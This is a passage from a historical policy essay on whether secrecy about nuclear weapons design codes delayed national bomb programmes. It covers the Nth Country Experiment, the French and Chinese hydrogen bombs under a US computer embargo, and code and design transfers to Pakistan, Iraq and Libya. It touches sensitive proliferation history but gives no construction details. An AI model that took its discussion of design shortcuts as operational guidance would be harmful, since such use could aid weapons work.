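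The size of the gap matters. If Livermore's codes predicted a smaller but still powerful explosion, a country relying on open calculations would have had a usable bomb but overestimated its strength. If they predicted hardly any explosion, the country's first test would have failed, and it would have needed time to correct the design. Livermore's verdict makes the first possibility more likely but does not rule out a large error.

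The codes don't account for all of the disagreement, either. Livermore could calibrate its codes against measurements from real explosions, and Wellerstein argues that American and Soviet designers got their confidence from such tests. Eby and Germain may also have had better data on the materials. A country that copied the codes would have acquired some of the test experience, because calibration changes the program itself, but it would still have lacked the test records and the colleagues who could judge whether the program was reliable for a new design. The critics' answer was also a calculation, and since nobody exploded the device, we don't know whose numbers were closer.

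The secret codes clearly offered a second estimate of the yield. That would be valuable to a government that could not test, but a government with a test site could measure the yield by exploding the device. The physicists themselves wrote that, in one sense, submitting a final design on paper was harder than preparing one for a real test, because designers who took part in the test would get feedback during construction and could still make changes.

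The redactions cover more than the yield. The Department partly declassified the summary report in 1995 but withheld the list of publications the physicists had used and the report's conclusions about whether the design was practicable (Burr 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*). The National Security Archive has appealed against the cuts in the report released in 2025. The fullest account, which the three physicists completed in December 1966, is not among the released papers. Joseph Durso requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the public record of his request lists it as awaiting a response.

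Wellerstein told Gizmodo that he would most like to know whether the newcomers reached their design in the same way as the scientists at Los Alamos. The answer also matters for the question of codes, because if the open literature had led them to an unusual design, Livermore's codes might have been less reliable for it, and the disagreement would be weaker evidence.

### From a credible design to a weapon

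Popular accounts draw a much stronger conclusion than the documents support. The summary above *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) states that three newcomers "could design a working atom bomb". *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (Nautilus, 2026) concludes that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon.

Frank rejected the idea that any three physicists could have done it. Livermore selected its physicists strictly, and its postdoctoral researchers even more strictly, looking for people who had shown they could do independent research. Frank placed all three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Many governments could have found three people as good, but the three were not a random sample, and Livermore ran the experiment only once.

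Working inside a weapons laboratory also exposed Dobson and Selden to possible leaks, which they carefully listed. Selden once heard the word "detonation" through an open door and left his office. When a secretary hurried round collecting notices for a seminar, the two physicists concluded that its subject must matter to the laboratory. They also attended a talk on weapons for employees' families, where the speaker said he would try to say nothing useful to any Nth country in the audience. They judged that none of this had helped much, and Selden thought a real foreign government would have found out far more about what Livermore was doing. Even so, they worked among people whose competence they could trust, and experienced staff provided every answer they received.

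Other conditions made the task harder than it would be for a real government. A serious programme would employ its designers full-time, let them argue with engineers in person, and have less reason to write such thorough reports for outsiders. In his preface to the summary report, Frank noted that the three physicists had missed the benefit of defending their work before equally talented colleagues from other specialties. Nobody can say whether these disadvantages outweighed the conditions that made the task easier.

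The largest gap is between having the drawings and building a bomb. Besides physicists and computing power, Dennis lists the need for chemists, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions able to manage a large construction project. The experiment tested only the physicists' work, and Livermore provided the computing. In an appendix to the summary report, C. R. Henry estimated that a small weapons factory would need about 400 operating and technical staff. The plants for the fissile material would cost around $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would employ several hundred more people.

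Real designs also fail for reasons their designers do not foresee. Livermore's first two devices failed in 1953, although its staff could read the Los Alamos documents. A committee of experts may find a paper design credible and still be wrong.

### What the experiment implies for design time

In the delay formula, D + s is the design time without foreign codes, and the experiment measured part of it. A small team, working mostly part-time, took 31 months to do the physics on paper and write the report. The experiment could not measure D, the design time with codes, because Livermore never gave the same task to a second team that had them.

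The chronology still permits a rough guess at s. The physicists had a complete design after 19 months and spent the next 12 on better calculations, revisions and reports. Suppose that secret codes would have saved all 12 of those months. That is probably generous, since codes would not have written the reports, although they might have saved some time earlier. Then s is 1 year and D is about 1.6 years. For a country that needs 4 years to make its fissile material,

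delay = max(4, 2.6) − max(4, 1.6) = 0.

A country that needs only 2 years would lose about seven months, because max(2, 2.6) − max(2, 1.6) = 0.6 years. Engineering and fabrication would add to the design time in both cases. If they added a year, the second country would lose the full year and the first would still lose nothing.

Which case is more realistic depends on how quickly a country can make fissile material. Henry expected producing it to be the "pacing process", leaving the weapons factory with only enough work for one shift a day. But he was describing plants already in operation and did not estimate how long they would take to build. The Soviet reactor, which took more than three years to work satisfactorily, is better evidence that making the material can take longer than designing the weapon.

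A government in a hurry might also need less design time than the experiment suggests. The physicists chose the harder of two approaches, partly because the challenge appealed to them, and wrote that they could have submitted a simpler design much sooner. Eby and Germain objected that the leaders of a real Nth country might care more about quick results than about interesting physics.

The physicists believed their fission design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing. They added that further study might change their minds, because they understood thermonuclear weapons only about as well as they had understood fission weapons early in the experiment.

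## The hydrogen bomb in France and China under a computer embargo

France and China could test their designs, unlike the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment. But a hydrogen bomb required much heavier calculations than a fission bomb, and they had no American codes to help. Both countries already had fissile material when they tested their first hydrogen bombs, so by the delay formula, their hydrogen bomb programs are a likely place to find a delay caused by code secrecy.

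France faced a second obstacle because the United States refused to license its largest computers for the French weapons programme. France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968, eight and a half years after its first fission bomb. China took the same step in less than three years, using weaker computers.

### Why the hydrogen bomb needed computers

A hydrogen bomb calculation has to link the chemical explosion, fission and fusion. *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016), an official history from the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), describes these three phases as closely coupled and extremely fast.

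A second CEA booklet, *Tera La saga des supercalculateurs*, explains why the computing work grows so quickly. If a program needs 1,000 cells to cover a line, it needs a million for a surface and a billion for a volume. Early programmers could manage only one dimension. Once nuclear reactions begin, the program must also track the direction and energy of neutrons and radiation. With 100 directions and 100 energy bands, it needs 10,000 numbers for every cell.

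Designers began using electronic computers for this work almost immediately. The first large problem run on ENIAC, an early American machine, was a hydrogen bomb calculation for Los Alamos in the winter of 1945–46.

However, a computer can only calculate the arrangement its users describe, so someone first has to think of a way for a fission explosion to set off fusion efficiently. Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found one in 1951, and the United States kept it secret along with its codes. Scientists in a country that lacked both could easily lose years because they didn't have the idea, and wrongly blame their codes for the delay.

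### How long each country took

*The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) compares the five early nuclear states. Its Soviet and British dates are generous, because the Soviet device of August 1953 did not use the key idea and the British test of May 1957 fell well short of its intended yield. The last column therefore counts the time to the Soviet test of November 1955 and the British test of November 1957.

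| Country | First fission test | First thermonuclear test, per Billaud and Journé | Interval | Interval on the stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months | same |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | August 1953 | 4 years | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 | 4 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | same |
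| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months | same |

France was slowest and China fastest on either count. Yet France started with advantages the Americans had lacked. Billaud and Journé point out that French scientists knew hydrogen bombs worked and roughly how large they were, and had powerful American-made computers that nobody had in the late 1940s.

### What the United States refused to sell

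American officials intended to slow France's nuclear weapons program. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), the White House told agencies to block equipment sales and other help that would significantly affect the "timing, quality or costs" of French nuclear forces.

This was awkward to apply to computers. Late in 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman asked for the State Department's view on two proposed computer sales. Rusk replied in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant* that the main issue was whether refusal would inhibit the French programme enough to justify interfering with trade. He called the matter complex and put off a recommendation. In the same letter he urged approval of a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235, because refusing it would cause only "minor technical inconvenience".

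*Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013) reports that the CEA was interested in the large machines that Control Data and IBM announced in 1964, and that Washington refused an export licence in May 1965. Some histories date the refusal, for a Control Data 6600, to May 1966. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise that let the CEA's civil side buy large computers but not its weapons directorate. The civil side received a Control Data 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968.

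The embargo denied France the Control Data 6600, but France kept the computers it already had. The weapons directorate's design centre at Limeil, near Paris, used an IBM Stretch, a model that IBM had developed for Los Alamos and that was the world's fastest computer when it appeared in 1961. The 6600 was about three times as fast, but the Stretch was comparable to what American weapons designers had used a few years earlier.

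The French weapons program may also have used computers outside its own facilities. CIA's *Foreign Computer Capabilities* (1969) lists several Control Data 6600s in France and concludes that the country "probably has enough large computers" to design refined nuclear weapons, provided that the French had adequate programs and made efficient use of machines both inside and outside their nuclear facilities. It does not report that they had run weapons calculations on the outside machines. The civil CEA's 6600 could have helped only late in the hydrogen bomb's development, because it arrived ten months before the test.

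French industry could not replace the embargoed computers in time either. In 1966 de Gaulle's government launched a national computing programme, which *Plan Calcul* (2022) places in the context of his Cold War foreign policy. According to the CIA, the programme's consortium had shown a mid-range prototype but had not yet put it into production.

### What held France up

Pierre Billaud directed Limeil from 1962 until the spring of 1966, when he lost the post under government pressure. His history, written with Venance Journé, is a detailed insider's account, but also a defence of his own record. He argues that the main obstacle to a French hydrogen bomb was political.

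The Defence Ministry wanted fission warheads for its bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, and it refused to fund thermonuclear studies. In July 1962 a minister mentioned 1970 as a possible date for a hydrogen bomb test. When Alain Peyrefitte, then the government's spokesman, asked de Gaulle whether that was too far off, the president replied that such things took a lot of time. His attitude changed when he realised that China might get a hydrogen bomb first. In January 1966 he told Peyrefitte, by then the minister responsible for atomic matters, that he wanted a test by 1968 at the latest. Even then, few others shared his urgency. That September his prime minister, Georges Pompidou, privately asked Peyrefitte why it mattered.

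The order in which France deployed its weapons supports Billaud, although CEA's booklet on simulation gives a different impression by crediting the 1968 test to eight years of effort. The first French land-based and submarine missiles, deployed in 1971, carried fission warheads, and the first thermonuclear warhead entered service in 1976 (CEA, 2025). The armed forces had evidently planned to manage for years without hydrogen bombs.

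In June 1965, the head of the fusion branch at Limeil proposed devoting all available computing power to a new code, which he considered the only sure way to solve the problem. Some of his colleagues also believed that the existing codes were wrong or inadequate. Billaud refused, because the centre had other weapons to design and because he thought the scientists needed a concept rather than a better program. When the branch head persisted, Billaud removed him.

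This quarrel is the best evidence that the embargo hindered France's weapons work. Limeil was rationing computer time a month after the licence refusal, if the refusal came in May 1965. With a second large machine, it might have written the new code and kept up its other work. But a machine ordered that spring would have taken months to arrive, and nobody knows whether the new code would have helped. Billaud's history includes only his own side of the quarrel.

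Later events mostly support him. Early in 1967 an engineer, Joseph Crozier, noticed something in his computer results that he could not explain. Bernard Lemaire worked out the cause, and in April Michel Carayol used it in a short note setting out the key idea that Ulam and Teller had found 16 years earlier. Limeil's existing codes and computers were therefore good enough to lead its scientists to the answer. But the clue came from a calculation, so more computing might have produced it sooner. Two tests in 1966 had also helped by confirming that the codes and their physical data were reliable, although the tests otherwise disappointed the designers.

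Organisational problems then delayed the work by several more months. Limeil's new head and the directorate's new research chief had trained in explosives and condensed matter, not nuclear physics. Carayol presented his idea so briefly and modestly that few people took it up, and Billaud regrets that he did not react positively himself. The responsible branch head liked the design but went on working on his own. The research chief did not add Carayol's design to the tests planned for the following summer until a meeting on 4 and 5 September 1967.

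Two weeks later a tip arrived from Sir William Cook, who had directed British thermonuclear research in the 1950s. He had given brief technical information to the French military attaché in London, which allowed the directorate to recognise Carayol's design as correct and drop the competing ones. Billaud estimates that this saved one or two months. It may have saved more, since he also thinks his colleagues would otherwise have tried the principle in a smaller device first. Cook's information would have helped far more before April 1967, when the French still lacked the idea.

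### Dividing up the eight and a half years

The French interval divides roughly into four periods. Nearly six years passed between the first fission test and de Gaulle's demand in January 1966. Limeil found the key idea 15 months after that. A decision on the idea came five months later, and the directorate built and tested the device in another 11 months.

American codes could have shortened the 15-month search, but by how much depends on which files France obtained. An executable would have simulated the designs that Limeil already had, and Limeil's own codes were showing that these performed badly. Source code might have revealed more, because a skilled reader could have noticed which physical effects the American programmers thought important. An input file for a real hydrogen bomb would have revealed the key idea immediately, but France would then have benefited from a stolen design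 rather than from a better code.

If foreign codes had eliminated both the search and the five-month wait, which is a generous assumption, France would have saved 20 months, about a fifth of the whole interval. Codes might also have shortened the construction phase a little. Before 1966, they might have helped the designers produce a convincing plan, and a ministry worried about costs might then have supported a hydrogen bomb earlier. But that would also have required political agreement, and the French forces had other priorities.

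The computer embargo cannot explain any delay before May 1965, and Carayol wrote his note six months before the civil CEA received its 6600. At most, the embargo could have prolonged the last two years of the search and the preparations for the test. Billaud and Journé blame the slow progress on the reluctance of the defence authorities and the priority given to fission warheads, and do not list the embargo as a cause.

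### China's faster test

The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme, but by the usual account it did not help with the hydrogen bomb. In 1957 it agreed to assist the programme and promised a sample atomic bomb. Soviet specialists helped with the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, and in 1958 Soviet weapons scientists lectured in Beijing on a fission design. Moscow withheld the sample bomb in 1959 and withdrew its advisers in 1960. This help probably led to an earlier Chinese fission test, and so to an earlier start for the interval in the table, but Chinese physicists had to find the key idea for the hydrogen bomb themselves.

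Billaud and Journé write that China put a lot of effort into the hydrogen bomb from the start of its programme. A small theoretical group began work around the end of 1960, almost four years before China had a fission bomb. Counting from then, China took about six and a half years to build a hydrogen bomb, so its lead over France looks much less dramatic. Chinese participants say that physicists led by Yu Min found the key idea in Shanghai in late 1965, after about three months of calculations on a Chinese-built computer. China tested the principle in December 1966 and a full hydrogen bomb the following June.

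The CIA knew little about China's computers, and said its information was too fragmented to estimate reliably how many there were. It believed that China had developed at least two large transistorised computers before the Cultural Revolution began in 1966, and compared one of them to Western production models of about 1959. China also imported advanced equipment, though seldom more than one copy of a model. The agency thought that these machines were probably adequate for a limited number of urgent weapons projects, but that China would need more and better computers to run many at once. It wrote this after the Chinese test, so it already knew that China had succeeded.

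### What the comparison can support

France did not need a Control Data 6600 to build its first hydrogen bomb. China designed one with domestic computers that were probably slower than France's Stretch, and the Americans had managed it in 1952 with much weaker machines than either. A faster machine might still have saved time, but two countries are far too few to estimate how much.

The comparison is weaker still as a test of code secrecy, because neither country had American codes. Measuring how much the codes would help requires a similar country that had them before its first hydrogen bomb test. Britain had already tested a hydrogen bomb when American cooperation resumed, so it cannot serve as that case.

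France and China also differed in other ways that could explain the gap:

- **Priority.** Chinese leaders wanted a hydrogen bomb from early on, whereas de Gaulle demanded one only in 1966. From his demand to the French test took two years and seven months, almost exactly the interval between China's two tests. The match is partly luck, because the Chinese had started their theoretical work years earlier.
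- **Staff.** France had capable physicists, as Carayol's discovery showed, but Billaud complains that its programme put people without nuclear training in charge and that dismissals damaged trust. How well the Chinese teams worked together is harder for outsiders to judge.
- **Fissile material.** China used enriched uranium in its first bomb, while France used plutonium. *French Nuclear Weapons Program* (1964) describes a stable French output of 1,600 tons of uranium metal a year, so ore was not scarce. But the French enrichment plant at Pierrelatte began producing weapons-grade uranium only in 1967. If the hydrogen bomb programme depended on that uranium, an earlier design would have had to wait for it.

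The French and Chinese programmes were also linked, because China's progress helped persuade de Gaulle to hurry. A faster Chinese programme could have led to an earlier French test without any change in French computing.

The embargo had more time to affect the weapons that France developed after 1968. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, written in the mid-1970s, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt treated the ban on advanced computers for French weapons design as still in force. When the French weapons directorate sought a Control Data 7600, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* recommended approving the sale. Kissinger wrote that refusal would not stop France from developing its forces, "though it may slow that process somewhat". He expected that, without the 7600, the French might try to combine several of the less advanced American computers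 they already owned.

France could also make up for weaker calculations by testing more. It carried out 46 atmospheric tests in Polynesia between 1966 and 1974, and the CEA considers that France could not have built up its arsenal in those years without full-scale tests. France may have run extra tests to avoid delays to its later warheads, so it is hard to tell how much weaker calculations alone would have delayed them.

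## Pakistan, Iraq and Libya: what foreign codes and designs gained them

France and China developed the hydrogen bomb without foreign codes. Pakistan, Iraq and Libya wanted simpler fission bombs and had more outside help. Pakistan bought two codes from the US government, and both Pakistan and Libya obtained drawings of a Chinese bomb. Iraq worked from declassified American papers and bought equipment and training abroad.

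Of the three countries, only Pakistan built nuclear weapons. If a lack of design knowledge had been holding these programmes back, Pakistan's should have sped up once the drawings or the codes arrived, and Libya, which had similar drawings, should at least have come close to a bomb.

### The codes that Pakistan bought

The best public evidence that codes got past American controls is GAO's 1989 audit. In May 1988 the Department of Energy's software centre held about 1,460 codes and was willing to sell about 870 of them to "sensitive" countries, a list of 57 that included communist states and countries suspected of developing nuclear weapons. The codes were cheap, with prices from about $50 to $4,500 according to GAO's *Software Distribution* (1987), an earlier audit of the same centre.

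For the 1989 audit, GAO traced the buyers of five codes that the laboratories had first developed for the weapons programme. It picked these five because intelligence agency officials said that communist or other sensitive countries had obtained them for their relevance to American weapons research. Between October 1984 and June 1988, the centre received 20 foreign and 16 domestic requests for them. The foreign buyers were in France, Japan, Belgium and Pakistan. Pakistan bought DYNA2D and DYNA3D, which calculate how stress affects components in two and three dimensions.

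Pakistan must have bought the codes in the first few months after October 1984, when GAO's figures begin. Officials told GAO that they started reviewing every request from a sensitive country in late 1984 or early 1985, and that Pakistan had received no codes from the centre since then.

The centre went on selling codes abroad after the review began. In fiscal years 1986 and 1987 it filled 219 foreign requests. By June 1988 officials had denied or were still reviewing 27 requests from sensitive countries, for a total of 43 codes. Six of those requests, for seven codes, came from countries such as Iraq, Iran and Pakistan. GAO combined denied and pending requests in one figure, so the number of denials is unknown.

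Even a strict review would have missed many transfers, because codes also left the laboratories in other ways. A Sandia official estimated that his laboratory developed about a hundred codes a year, but it sent the centre only 16 in fiscal 1987. Foreign scientists often wrote directly to laboratory staff, and Los Alamos sent a code to Poland in response to one such request. Sellers in Japan were marketing DYNA3D with pictures taken from Livermore's literature. GAO reports that after the audit, the Department told the laboratories to send the centre all their unclassified weapons-related codes. It also began building a log of information sent abroad, though the log would not cover every foreign request.

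Companies could give software away without knowing who wanted it. *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright 2001) describes an American explosives expert who demonstrated his latest program to a civilian firm in South Africa. He did not know that his audience included a member of the country's nuclear weapons programme, which was the real customer.

DYNA2D and DYNA3D were not design codes, since they do not by themselves model a nuclear explosion. But Sandia and Los Alamos officials told GAO that knowledgeable people could use many of the centre's codes in weapons development with little effort. A new programme may have few such people.

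Officials also disagreed about the six unclassified reports that Iraq, Israel and Pakistan had obtained. A Los Alamos official, like the Sandia official who changed his mind, doubted that the reports would help a weapons programme. He added that the laboratories had released far more useful material for valid reasons, which raises doubts about the controls as a whole. GAO could not determine whether any of the Department's information had helped a country develop nuclear weapons.

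Pakistan and other sensitive countries were buying equipment in the same period, which makes the effect of the two structural codes even harder to isolate. In 1987, twelve sensitive countries made about 1,160 requests to import American hardware with both civil and weapons uses, and the Commerce Department approved all but 23. At least 290 of the approved requests were for facilities suspected of nuclear weapons work. Checks on computer buyers could also be lax. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Pakistan*, State Department staff at the embassy in Pakistan were asked in March 1988 to check a computer buyer located at a military facility, and they vouched for the buyer without visiting.

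### A bomb design with the uranium to match

Pakistan's leaders decided to seek nuclear weapons in 1972. The country's main route to fissile material began with A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment company. There he learned about gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines used for enrichment. From 1976 he led an enrichment project in Pakistan. In a 1999 interview cited by Albright, Khan said he had bought most of the project's equipment through front companies abroad, including some in Japan and Singapore, which charged commissions of 15 to 25 per cent.

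China offered Pakistan a second source of material, along with a design. *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (Unredacted, 2009) traces the arrangement to a 1976 meeting between Mao Zedong and Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto. Smith and Warrick report in a Washington Post story, *Pakistan’s Khan confirms China’s help with nukes*, that a Pakistani military aircraft left the Chinese city of Urumqi in 1982 with enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs. China also supplied drawings of a simple weapon it had already tested. By Khan's account, it sent uranium for Pakistan's centrifuges too, some of it already slightly enriched, so Chinese help may have shortened the work on both material and design.

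Ploughshares' *China supplied weapon-grade uranium to Pakistan, Khan asserts* quotes Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, who knew of no other case in which a nuclear weapon state gave highly enriched uranium to a non-nuclear country for military use.

Most of these details come from Khan, who had reason to exaggerate his role. He wrote that China made the gift "upon my personal request", according to The Hindu. Pakistan's foreign ministry dismissed the story as "baseless", according to Democracy Now!'s *Pakistan Denies Report of China Nuclear Ties* (2009). But the transfer itself has other support. Physics Today's *Khan documents confirms Chinese help in nuclear weapon research* reports that American officials said they had known about it for decades and had once privately confronted China, which denied it.

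The table lists the main steps in order. The blog post *Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program* (2017) dates the Chinese delivery to 1981 instead of 1982. Most histories date Pakistan's first cold test to March 1983. A cold test checks part of a weapon's design by firing its conventional explosives without the fissile material needed for a nuclear explosion.

| Date | Design and testing | Fissile material |
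|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Decision to seek nuclear weapons | |
| 1976 | | Khan's enrichment project begins |
| 1981 or 1982 | Chinese drawings arrive | Chinese uranium for two bombs arrives |
| March 1983 | First cold test | |
| Late 1984 or early 1985 | Pakistan buys DYNA2D and DYNA3D | |
| By 1985 | | Pakistan can make its own weapons-grade uranium |
| May 1998 | First nuclear tests | |

The American codes arrived about a year and a half after the first cold test, too late to have contributed to it. They may have helped Pakistan refine its bomb or fit it to an aircraft or missile, but no later step in this chronology came soon enough after the purchase to show that they did.

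The Chinese drawings are more likely to have sped up Pakistan's work, since they arrived a year or two before the cold test. But the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, a rival of Khan's laboratory, carried out that test, and it had been working on a design for years. It is unclear how much its designers used the Chinese drawings, or whether the test would have come later without them.

### Three years in storage

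According to Khan's accounts, as the 2017 blog post relates them, the Chinese uranium was a loan, which Pakistan kept in storage until 1985. By then Pakistan could enrich its own uranium and offered to return the Chinese material. China replied that Pakistan could keep it, in gratitude for Pakistan's help with Chinese centrifuges.

If this is right, Pakistan had a proven design and enough fissile material for two bombs for about three years, and apparently left the material unused. Its designers already had drawings of a bomb that worked, so the unused material is weak evidence that they were stuck. Foreign codes would have added little unless Pakistan wanted to change the design.

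Dennis would attribute the wait to a lack of skill. He judges that the gift had "minimal effect on the speed" of Pakistan's programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build a bomb, which meant reinventing the tacit knowledge behind the Chinese device. The Soviet Union and Britain had to do the same with their copies of the American bomb.

Politics could also explain it. A government that regards uranium as a loan may hesitate to turn it into bomb parts. Pakistan was also receiving large amounts of American aid during the war in Afghanistan, and an obvious move towards a weapon would have put that aid at risk. Both explanations may be true, and Khan's account doesn't show how much each mattered.

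Deccan Herald, relaying the press reports, describes the gift as a do-it-yourself kit that "significantly speeded" Pakistan's effort. Dennis cites the same Washington Post story but reaches the opposite conclusion, so the disagreement is about interpretation. Neither side estimates when Pakistan would have had a bomb without the gift. Dennis reasons from the history of other programmes, while the contrary view relies on Khan, who took credit for arranging the deal.

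Counting from 1972, Pakistan ran its first cold test after about 11 years and had its own weapons-grade uranium after about 13. In the delay formula, D + s was about 11 and M about 13. The design seems to have been ready first, so secrecy about foreign codes would not have delayed a bomb made from Pakistani uranium. The two-year margin is rough, because a successful cold test does not mean a weapon is ready to use.

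Chinese uranium reduced M to 9 or 10 years, so a government in a hurry would have been waiting for its designers in 1982. Secrecy could then have delayed it by a year or two, until the cold test. But Pakistan did not use the uranium after the cold test either, which suggests that its leaders were not in such a hurry. On balance, the chronology supports Dennis on the date of the first bomb.

The drawings may still have been valuable, even if they did not get Pakistan a bomb any sooner. They showed a weapon that had worked for China, which would have given Pakistan's leaders more confidence in a bomb they had never exploded. Pakistan did not carry out a nuclear test until May 1998, when it responded within weeks to a series of Indian tests. By then it had probably been able to build a bomb for more than a decade, and GAO was already citing published reports of its nuclear weapons capability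 in 1989.

Better calculations could have provided some of the same confidence. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) cites a Department of Energy study which found that high-performance computers could benefit the Chinese, Indian and Pakistani weapons programmes. The Department completed the study in June 1998, a month after Pakistan's tests, so any benefit to Pakistan would have been for later weapons.

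### Iraq: a late design and even later material

No other government gave Iraq a tested design or a supply of weapons-grade uranium. Iraq started a secret programme to enrich uranium in 1981 and decided only in 1987 to build the facilities for making weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors dismantled the programme and reconstructed its history, so outsiders know more about it than about most others.

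Inspectors had to work against Iraqi concealment. Iraq denied any weapons development until October 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It then admitted that it had carried out weapons research at Al Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre, and had built a second site, Al Atheer, partly to turn that research into weapons. Iraqi officials later confirmed that they had tried to hide or destroy the evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign that Iraq had succeeded in producing a nuclear weapon. But in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the agency conceded that it was still uncertain about the extent of foreign help and some of the programme's achievements.

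The available evidence on Iraq's design work shows one way secrecy can slow designers. Albright reports that Iraq's weapons group drew up its equipment list from declassified papers on the Manhattan Project. The Iraqis did not know whether those papers were accurate or complete, so they planned extensive tests of every major component of the bomb. A design or calibrated code that they trusted would have let them skip some of that work. So s was probably greater than zero for Iraq, though nobody has estimated its size.

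Money did not solve all of Iraq's problems either. In August 1987 Khidir Hamza, then head of the weapons group, took a delegation to Germany to look for equipment. Two companies offered a metal foundry for about $120 million, or $200 million with buildings. The Iraqis said they wanted it for tungsten. The companies realised this was untrue but were willing to sell anyway. Hamza's team wondered whether the companies were working for Western intelligence, and Iraq eventually turned the offer down. Firms in Sweden, Britain and Japan did train Iraqis to use specialised X-ray machines and high-speed cameras as part of other purchases.

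This was slow, but the supply of material was further behind. Iraq had expected its enrichment plants to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, inspectors found no sign that Iraq had ever produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material. Ten years after the enrichment programme began, Iraq had not made enough for a bomb.

One reason was that Iraq invested heavily in calutrons, the magnetic separators that the United States had used in the Second World War. Dennis writes that foreign intelligence agencies misjudged the programme because they expected Iraq to start where other countries had left off, not to repeat the Manhattan Project. Even with its wartime plants running, the United States had needed about a year to collect enough uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Dennis thinks Iraq might have built a bomb eventually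 but could never have built many with calutrons.

By the delay formula, secrecy about codes had not delayed Iraq's bomb by 1991, because Iraq still had no fissile material for one. Iraq's leaders seem to have planned accordingly, since they waited six years after starting enrichment to order the weapons facilities.

Iraq had highly enriched uranium in the fuel of its research reactors, which international inspectors monitored. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a "crash programme" to divert that fuel to a bomb. If the programme had succeeded, Iraq would have had to wait months rather than years for material, and the unfinished design would probably have determined how soon it could build a bomb. Inspectors later accounted for all the fuel and removed it.

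Iraq's crash programme is a good argument for keeping design information secret even when fissile material is scarce. A programme has spare time for design work only while it waits for material, and theft, diversion or a gift can end that wait quickly, as China's shipment did for Pakistan. Secrecy that seems useless during the wait would then begin to delay the programme.

Iraq also sought foreign software to help it produce material for a bomb. An American company, Mechanical Technology Incorporated, trained a senior Iraqi centrifuge expert to use programs that calculate how a spinning rotor behaves. An Iraqi procurement company joined a University of Virginia research consortium on rotating machinery in 1989, although Albright could not tell whether Iraq gained anything from it. Such codes would reduce M rather than D, so controls on them could delay a bomb even when controls on weapon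 codes could not. Iraq's centrifuges were still far from producing material for a bomb when the war began, so we cannot tell from its history how much time such software would save.

### Libya: drawings with nobody to use them

Libya bought its help from Khan's network, a black market that he and his partners built from the contacts they had used to supply Pakistan. According to Deccan Herald, Libya confirmed in 2003 that the network had sold it Chinese weapon design information. American officials worried that Khan had given similar information to Iran.

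Besides drawings, Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, including the means to machine the fissile material, according to Dennis. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, often bought advanced weapons from the West that his armed forces could not operate. If Khan had delivered the whole system, Libya would have depended on him for every skill needed to run it. Dennis suggests that Khan might even have sold the Libyans slightly defective equipment, since they could hardly have checked it.

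Khan's network never delivered the full system to Libya. When Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, it had crates of centrifuge parts but no working enrichment plant and no bomb.

Drawings of a tested weapon are clearly not enough for a country that has neither material nor experienced engineers. In the delay formula, Libya's M had no foreseeable end, so even a perfect design would not have produced a bomb any sooner. It is harder to say how much the drawings would have helped later, but they might have saved Libya's designers years if the country had got its centrifuges running.

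Pakistan and Libya both had Chinese design information, but only Pakistan succeeded in building a bomb. Pakistan also had an enrichment plant, a large body of trained scientists and more than a decade of weapons research, and any of these would explain the difference. The comparison still shows that a government can't just buy the plans for a bomb and soon have one.

### Is it enough to guard the material?

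These histories support the broader argument that fissile material is what limits most weapons programmes, and that governments should concentrate on guarding it. Muth takes this argument unusually far in *Open-Source Nukes*, a 2025 law journal article. He calls the scarcity and careful custody of fissile material the "paramount safeguard" against nuclear weapons, and he would abandon the secrecy of basic designs.

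Muth argues that knowledge spreads further every year, whereas uranium does not become more common or much easier to enrich. Basic fission bombs are 1940s technology, and he compares keeping their design secret to keeping the microwave oven secret for ever. He also thinks that secrecy does harm by driving new programmes into clandestine, dangerous experiments near people's homes. He therefore thinks governments should publish tested, safe designs for simple weapons, much as Volvo let other car makers use its three-point seat belt. He acknowledges that this is a minority view.

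The first half of his argument fits Iraq and Libya well. It also fits the Soviet Union, whose reactor was late, and 16 of Hymans's 17 weapons projects, which had to start without separated fissile material. While those countries were still waiting for uranium or plutonium, publishing a design would have made little difference to when they got a bomb.

Publishing designs could still be dangerous. If a state obtained fissile material through a gift like China's or a diversion like the one Iraq attempted, a published design would remove the remaining obstacle. Design secrecy would be worthless only if custody of fissile material were nearly perfect, and in that case publishing the designs would gain little except the safety benefit that Muth hopes for.

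Even that benefit is uncertain. Muth concedes in a footnote that a country with little test data finds it very hard to predict a weapon's yield, and that any serious programme will probably test extensively. A government that distrusted a foreign drawing might run as many experiments as Iraq planned to run when working from its Manhattan Project papers.

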